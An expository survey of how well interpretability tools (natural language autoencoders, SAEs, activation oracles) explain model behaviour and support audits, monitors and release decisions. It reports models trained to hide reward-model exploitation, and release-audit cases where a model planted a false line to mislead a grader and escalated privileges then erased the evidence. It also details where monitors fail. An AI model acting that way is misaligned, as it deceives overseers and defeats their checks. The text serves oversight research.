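Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say yes to "Can penguins fly?" Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict what the model would do on a changed input like this. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used it to evaluate the explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave of their own answers. The method also applies to automated explanations, but the paper's numbers may not carry over because automated explanations describe components or activations.

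In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. The explanation is coherent, and a reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

For each explanation of a yes-or-no answer, the researchers had the two models write ten related questions. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it did not. The main measure is

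precision = questions where the model gives the implied answer / questions with an implied answer

Precision is the share of the answers implied by an explanation that the model gives, so five out of six is 83%. It averaged 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random answers. Explanations written before the answer were about as precise as those written after it. When a model had to justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations.

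Chen and colleagues also had people rate the explanations' plausibility. For each question, they correlated these ratings with precision across four explanations, one from each combination of model and method. The average correlation was 0.012, while the correlation between different raters' plausibility scores was 0.388. Raters agreed somewhat on which explanations sounded convincing, but their ratings were almost useless for predicting which explanation would lead to correct predictions. This kind of comparison is missing for descriptions of components.

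The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than 0.012. Only about 59% of the related questions had an implied answer, so each precision score is based on about six questions, and the noise from such small samples pulls the correlation towards zero. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that training models to write explanations people like will make them more accurate.

The experiment also lacked a comparison with readers who had no explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes this comparison, using a two-phase design in which people and model judges make predictions with and without the explanation.

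### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied the same idea to tools that read activations. Their pipeline, CHIVE, searches a model's responses to ordinary prompts for strange behaviour, then edits the prompts to find what causes it.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the upper limit wrongly in 26 of 30 responses (87%), for example by giving the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "a" and "b", and in 57% when they were named "upper" and "lower", so the original names had evidently misled it. Adding a comment that explained each parameter only reduced the error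 rate from 87% to 73%.

CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviours, then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt for each one and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses. The researchers turn some of these edits into claims that the edit would change the frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the rest. The renaming changed the frequency by 83 points, so that claim is true. The false claims are hard to rule out because they come from edits that Opus thought worth trying.

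A predictor model then reads the conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. One version of the predictor has nothing else to go on. The others can make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations,
- an NLA, which describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per call, or
- an SAE, which lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their automated labels.

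The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the AUC for telling true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also did not help Opus 4.8 with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers found no improvement when they varied the number of calls and tokens, or when they had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

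The predictors did pay attention to the explanation tools. In one case, Gemma filled in a Twitch channel name, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned, copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, Gemma gave a wrong reason for a piece of code, and the NLA text helped the predictor see that the reason was a memorised association, independent of the surrounding code.

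These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When the NLA changed Opus's answer, it usually shifted the answer towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The NLA's text usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, a judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three (0.6%). Reading the NLA's description of every token, instead of only those the predictor chose, raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding these hints to the prediction based on the conversation raised its AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read in the conversation.

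The tools in this test could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation swaps because using them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to interventions. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without trying the edit. At least a little improvement is possible, because a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers trained on such claims slightly outperformed Opus on the full, unfiltered set.

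Training Qwen to explain its behaviour in its own words worked less well. Five other models of varying ability read Qwen's explanations and predicted the effects of edits. The explanations Qwen wrote before training helped none of them. Those it wrote after training helped the weaker models but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

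### Finding a planted objective

Tools of this kind have done better in auditing games, in which an investigator looks for something that researchers have hidden in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was secretly motivated to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, which score another model's answers during training. It had first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

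The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the target and use different sets of tools. To win, the agent had to establish that the target knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

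In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the NLA's descriptions linked the chocolate to "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

This is an advantage for NLAs, but at least 85% of the audits that used one still failed. An overseer could improve the odds by running many audits, but would then have to work out which of the conflicting reports was right.

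The comparison with SAEs was also somewhat uneven. The researchers trained both tools on generic text, but the NLA was a copy of the target, so it already contained information about the Oxford study. This matters little to an auditor, because the information came from the target, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the descriptions were faithful to particular activations.

Success also depended on the choice of layer. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor without that research might well have used the later layer and missed the motive.

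When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. Agents with access to all the training data benefited from an NLA, apparently because without one they searched mainly the data from later stages. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found in either case.

### What an NLA can reveal about a model

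Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, separately tested several abilities of NLAs for Qwen3-8B, including whether they can reveal things that the model has picked up but does not report when asked. Qwen had to guess the age of a blog's author, when a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 wordings tried for each question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an overseer with access to a stronger model would have had less need for the NLA.

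Another test examined whether the NLA's descriptions could show what caused Qwen's mistakes. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen chose the marked answer, they asked the question again without the hint, as Denamganaï did. A judge then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and tried to distinguish 438 cases in which the square had caused the mistake from 438 in which it had not. The judge's performance improved during the first 100 training steps but not afterwards, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA improved it substantially.

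Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. But in Denamganaï's experiment, a linear probe found this information in the activations, which suggests that a lack of information is not the whole reason.

*Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a small independent study by Sood, reports a similar gap for two other NLAs. The models answered opinion questions under various kinds of pressure, such as a user stating a preference. A simple classifier could identify the model's answer almost perfectly from the NLA's text, but its AUC for whether the pressure had changed the answer was only about 0.6 on survey questions. On one set of these questions, a probe of the same activations scored 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the text.

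Sood also added a sentence to each description that correctly stated whether the user's opinion had swayed the model. The reconstructed activation was no more accurate than when the added sentence stated the opposite. Training an NLA for reconstruction may therefore give it no reason to mention the cause.

Longer training can make an NLA worse at some tasks. In the study by Bazzani and Mossing, performance on every test improved in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a word that a model had learned to conceal. But they became worse at identifying the period of a book and at mentioning a plausible method behind a maths answer, even though their reconstructions were still improving. The researchers think the NLAs may replace details that contribute little to reconstruction with details that contribute more. An auditor who picks the NLA with the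 highest FVE could therefore end up with a less useful one.

They also tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for factual accuracy, for which Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the text and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a passage about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the one trained with the extra reward mentioned a "likely university setting".

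Using the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer, but the NLA was less likely to detect concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. The judge was also told to ignore claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. The reward therefore improves claims that a reader could already check against the text, but it is unclear whether it makes claims about the model's inner state more reliable.

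### Why the results differ

The auditing game and CHIVE led to different conclusions about NLAs partly because their tasks differed. In the game, the agent had to notice an out-of-place concept. A recipe request has nothing to do with reward models, so any mention of them in a description is a clue by itself. In CHIVE's randomNum example, the prompt already contains the names "max" and "min", so a description that mentions them adds nothing unless it also links them to the mistake. An NLA can help in the game if its information claims are true, but explaining the mistake requires an effect claim, which NLA text rarely contains.

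Planted behaviour may also be easier to detect than behaviour that arises naturally. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after further training on a narrow topic. When researchers amplify the average difference and add it back while the model writes, the text often reveals the topic. A tool that finds a planted objective may be detecting such a trace.

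The strength of the trace depends on how the researchers plant the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposition to AI regulation, and had an agent audit them. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made auditing harder still. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. The Haiku model in Anthropic's game had learned about reward-model biases from synthetic documents, which may have made its motive easier to find.

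In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts. To separate the training method from the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted seven training methods so that each quirk appeared about equally often under all of them. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time.

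The researchers then trained new models to learn the quirks by imitating the first models' responses. The new models showed the quirks about as often as the models they imitated, but the success rate for them was only 16.3%. It was 5.6% when the original model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. One possible reason is that the data used to plant a quirk is often written in an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the activations. A model that learns from another model's ordinary responses does not pick up this trace.

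Mixing unrelated text into the training data had no consistent effect on how hard a quirk was to find, though researchers had expected it to hide the quirk. In eight comparisons on one of the models, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four. The best results generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of the original model, which auditors of a real model often don't have. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones. But an auditing method that works on one planted behaviour could easily fail on the same behaviour in a model that was trained differently.

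Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, a use that CHIVE does not test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this adds much when someone has already noticed the behaviour. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, left out the causes that the NLA had suggested, and asked for five guesses at the cause of each. For every behaviour, both models included the NLA's suggested cause in their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. When asked why a model had replied in Russian, Opus 4.1 guessed faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts.

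People who knew the causes had written the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden objectives, where there may be no known behaviour to describe. But when an overseer can already see the behaviour, the harder problem is usually deciding which of several plausible causes is correct. If editing the prompt can settle the question, a complete CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars. Explanations of activations would be most valuable where no such edit exists, such as when an overseer wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Such explanations are also hardest to check in those cases.

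## What overseers can rest on explanation pipelines

Anthropic already reads automated explanations when it assesses a model before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the use of NLAs in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Bazzani and Mossing mention their use during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. An explanation needs to be more accurate when overseers use it to decide that a model is safe than when they use it to decide where to look for problems, because an error could then put a dangerous model into use instead of just wasting an afternoon.

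### Use in release audits

Several published findings concern motives that the models did not state. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, but it used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA explanations described the model as reasoning about a grader and using the line to mislead it. In another case, an early version of Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence, and the explanations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. For Opus 4.8, NLAs turned up cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

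An auditor could see the false line and the deleted evidence without an NLA. The explanations added a motive, which is much harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning further in the even-number experiment, but with a different model and an artificial task.

The Russian replies are a better example because the auditors could use the explanations to find evidence outside the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka", which seemed an obvious cue, appeared in the message. When the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

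The auditors then looked at five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other languages, so the verbaliser was unlikely to be naming languages at random. The model seemed to keep treating the user as "really" a speaker of another language, so the auditors suspected that half-translated training examples were to blame, and they later found some. Retraining without those examples would test most directly whether they caused the behaviour, but finding them already supports the hypothesis much better than more NLA text could.

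Anthropic's rules for reading NLAs follow from cases like this. Auditors read for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, check claims about the text against the text itself, and try to corroborate a finding by another method before relying on it. The position of a claim can matter too. When Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged tool's answer, deception appeared in the explanations only at the token where the model reported its own result. The auditors concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

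The rule about repetition has weaker support for claims about motives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it only on claims about the input text, by checking whether a claim at the last token also appeared at the nine before it. Neighbouring activations are similar, and the same verbaliser reads all of them, so it could easily repeat a mistaken interpretation. Šekrst and Geld make a related objection to the advice to corroborate. Auditors can check an explanation of ordinary behaviour by steering the model or searching its training data. For a hidden objective in a production model, there may be no independent record to check, in which case auditors can only read for themes.

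### From audits to monitors

Unlike an audit, which covers selected transcripts, a monitor has to work continuously. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic considers monitors that read activations increasingly urgent, because a monitor that sees only the text will miss more as models do more of their work internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

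According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, and researchers do not understand their effectiveness or limits well.

NLAs also require a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript produces about 5 million tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, although long transcripts are common in audits. Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring of a model during training for the same reason.

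Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of explanations needed by averaging the activations over a window of text and explaining only the average. How well this worked depended on how widely the information was spread through the text. For models trained to conceal a secret word, the word appeared mostly in explanations of activations at the start of the reply, so wider windows diluted it. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look up facts or records with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Explanations of activations throughout the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", and wider windows made these signs easier to detect until the window extended beyond the passage. An overseer therefore has to choose a window size without knowing how long the suspicious passage will be. Training an NLA on windows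 of several sizes helped with the secret words at wide windows, but the overseer would still have to choose a size.

### Whether a model suspects a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. Models sometimes mention this suspicion, but they could also have it without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had a grader decide whether each explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged a transcript if the grader found at least one explanation that did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

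More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output contained no stated suspicion. The table shows some of the rates that Anthropic and the researchers report.

| Source of the transcripts | Flagged by the NLA measure |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
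| Ordinary use of claude.ai | Under 1% |

Both of the flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the measure changed too. The comparison between tests and real use was the first of three manipulations. In the second, they took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched control prompt, and used it to steer the model. Steering towards the testing prompt raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. In the third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had "just synthesized" a compound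 in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that represents artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the manipulations in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. In the chemistry example, the new version is more realistic but also has a different format. Steering is somewhat better evidence, since the two prompts were meant to differ only in whether they mentioned testing. But an NLA that correctly describes an added signal about testing may still misdescribe a naturally occurring signal about formatting.

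Some of the explanations counted as signs of awareness strengthen the objection. They include "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question". A model can detect the style of a well-known benchmark without representing that it is being tested. The explanation "this is a safety evaluation context" comes closer to describing awareness of being tested. Even this explanation would not show that such awareness changed the model's behaviour. That would take a test of whether the model acts differently when only the awareness changes.

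The percentages also depend on the rule for flagging a transcript. If the grader wrongly flags a fraction q of explanations, and its errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

With an error rate of one in 1,000 explanations, the rule would therefore flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake. It can also miss real awareness. If signs of suspicion appear at 20 of 2,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including one. The rule seems to have missed awareness in a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, where the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly voiced suspicion. Sampling was not the only reason, since the explanations did not show awareness even at tokens next to the relevant sentence.

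Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything. They prefer it to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript was a test, because the model could then combine clues it had not considered while responding, or could lie. An overseer who finds a high rate has good reason to make the test more realistic and run it again, but a low rate does not show that the model believed the test was real use.

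### How people respond to convincing explanations

An overseer may also trust an explanation more than it deserves, and experiments on AI advice give some reason to expect this. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations to it did not help further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

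In an experiment with 308 participants, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the suggested answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. An explanation can help if the reader can verify it with little effort. A reader can check a claim that a record belongs to the Joseon dynasty by looking at the text, but has no similarly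 easy way to check a claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader.

All three experiments concern explanations of single answers or decisions, so they don't show how an overseer would respond to thousands of feature labels or a page of NLA text. The newer NLA auditing game and CHIVE don't show this either, because the readers in both were language models. An earlier version of the auditing game is closer evidence because its investigators were people. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams of researchers investigate a model with a hidden objective, and three succeeded with methods that included SAEs and searches of the training data. This shows that people can use such tools in a successful audit, but the study did not test how often a misleading explanation would lead them to the wrong conclusion.

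A direct experiment would give some overseers the real explanations of a model with a planted fault and others fluent explanations taken from a harmless model, then count how many in each group approved the faulty model. It could also test the effect of summarising the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents can summarise NLA output across many activations, which saves time. But if contradictions make people more cautious, as in Kim and colleagues' study, a summary that removes them could make an unreliable explanation more persuasive.

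### An alarm built on a label

Suppose an overseer finds a neuron whose label names a dangerous topic and sets an alarm to ring whenever it fires. The neuron fires on 64% of inputs about the topic, the average precision that Huang and colleagues measured for highly rated neuron explanations. Assume that it also fires on 1% of other inputs. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are about the topic, the alarm catches 64 and misses 36. It also rings for 1% of the other 99,900 inputs, which makes 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

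64 / (64 + 999) ≈ 6%

At five minutes each, reviewing all 1,063 alarms would take almost 90 hours.

The result is poor because the topic is rare, so even a small error rate on the other inputs produces far more false alarms than true ones. The table shows two ways to improve it. In the last row, an alarm requires two neurons to fire together, and their errors are assumed to be independent.

| Alarm | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
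|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, 1% error on other inputs | 64 | 36 | 999 | 6% |
| One neuron, 0.1% error on other inputs | 64 | 36 | 100 | 39% |
| Two neurons, each with 1% error | 41 | 59 | 10 | 80% |

The two-neuron alarm saves a lot of work but misses most of the dangerous inputs. The two neurons' errors would probably not be independent in practice, because neurons with the same label may respond to the same misleading words. The noisier alarm may be better for deciding which transcripts deserve a closer, more resource-intensive review.

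Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested alarms of roughly this kind on open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their automated descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly, and a readout of what they contribute to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier is therefore usually the better choice for an overseer who already has labelled examples, and neurons are more useful for a new concern for which nobody has collected examples yet.

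In either case, the overseer should measure the alarm's error rates on inputs like those it will receive in use. Once the overseer knows those rates, the label's accuracy matters much less, because the reason to rely on the neuron is then the measurements rather than the label that helped someone find it.

Better labels would help with the search, but they are expensive. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built to investigate features cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At that rate, explaining a million features would cost $390,000 to $1.7 million, compared with about $200 for the standard pipeline, and explaining the 34 million features of the largest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $13 million to $58 million. The agent's explanations scored no better than the standard ones, although Parkhamchuk and Payne found them better on some features where the standard ones had failed.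 It makes more sense to label every feature with the standard pipeline and use the agent only on the features a decision depends on, which would cost at most $170 for 100 features.

That plan depends on the overseer being able to find the right features from the automated labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are mainly about the output, and that automated methods describe all of these incorrectly. An overseer searching the labels for a dangerous effect could miss such a feature because its label describes only the text that activates it.

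### What different decisions require

| Decision | Cost of relying on a wrong explanation | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate | Wasted time | A specific claim that someone can check |
| Raising an alarm | Missed cases and needless reviews | Error rates measured on realistic inputs |
| Editing a model | New faults, or a danger that only seems to have gone | Interventions with matched controls, repeated on reworded prompts and unrelated tasks |
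| Declaring a model safe | Release of a dangerous model | A high detection rate for many kinds of planted fault, together with evidence that does not come from explanations |

Even an unreliable explanation can help overseers choose what to investigate. If one explanation in ten leads to a real fault and each takes an hour to check, overseers find a fault every ten hours on average. The main danger is that striking explanations distract overseers from faults that the explanations do not mention.

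Overseers need evidence about what a component does before they edit a model, since the wrong edit can leave the dangerous behaviour in place. Shone and Dunlap found that adding the outputs of neurons chosen partly by their labels steered models about as well as trained methods did. But a change in the output does not show that the model has lost the underlying ability. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An overseer who saw only the lower test scores would have thought the knowledge was gone.

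### When an audit finds nothing

A decision to release a model often depends on what auditors failed to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risks from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes its conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". According to Redwood Research, the argument is that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. The strength of the argument depends on that probability, the detection rate.

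Let p be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit and d the probability that the audit finds it if it exists. If the audit never reports an objective that isn't there, the probability of a hidden objective after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the probability p that a model has a hidden objective is 10% before the audit, and the audit's detection rate d is 15%, the highest success rate Anthropic reports for NLA-equipped agents without access to the training data. A clean result then lowers the probability only to 8.6%. To lower it to 1%, the audit would have to detect about 91% of hidden objectives.

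Ten audits with a 15% detection rate would lower the probability to about 2% if they were independent, but repeated audits with the same tool are not. In the auditing game, NLAs that read a later layer never generated text about reward models, so running them ten times would probably have produced ten clean results. The 15% rate also comes from one planted objective, and a naturally occurring one could be easier or harder to find.

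An NLA can also miss an objective that is active only in situations the auditors did not test, or one that is present in the activations in a form the verbaliser cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator who believes NLAs reveal a model's "true thoughts" could treat the absence of a worrying explanation as exoneration.

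Behavioural tests have serious weaknesses, but methods for reading activations also miss things and make mistakes. Some people argue that interpretability is still the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can easily fake its behaviour but not its internal processing. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* calls this "an isolated demand for rigor", meaning that it holds behavioural tests to a strict standard but not interpretability.

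Overseers do better to combine methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview considered explanations along with experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and whether the model could keep secrets or reason without writing its thoughts down. Evidence that a model cannot carry out a complicated deception, for instance, remains useful even if the NLA has missed the model's objective. An overseer can add a clean NLA result to such evidence, but should give it only as much weight as the NLA's record of finding planted faults supports.
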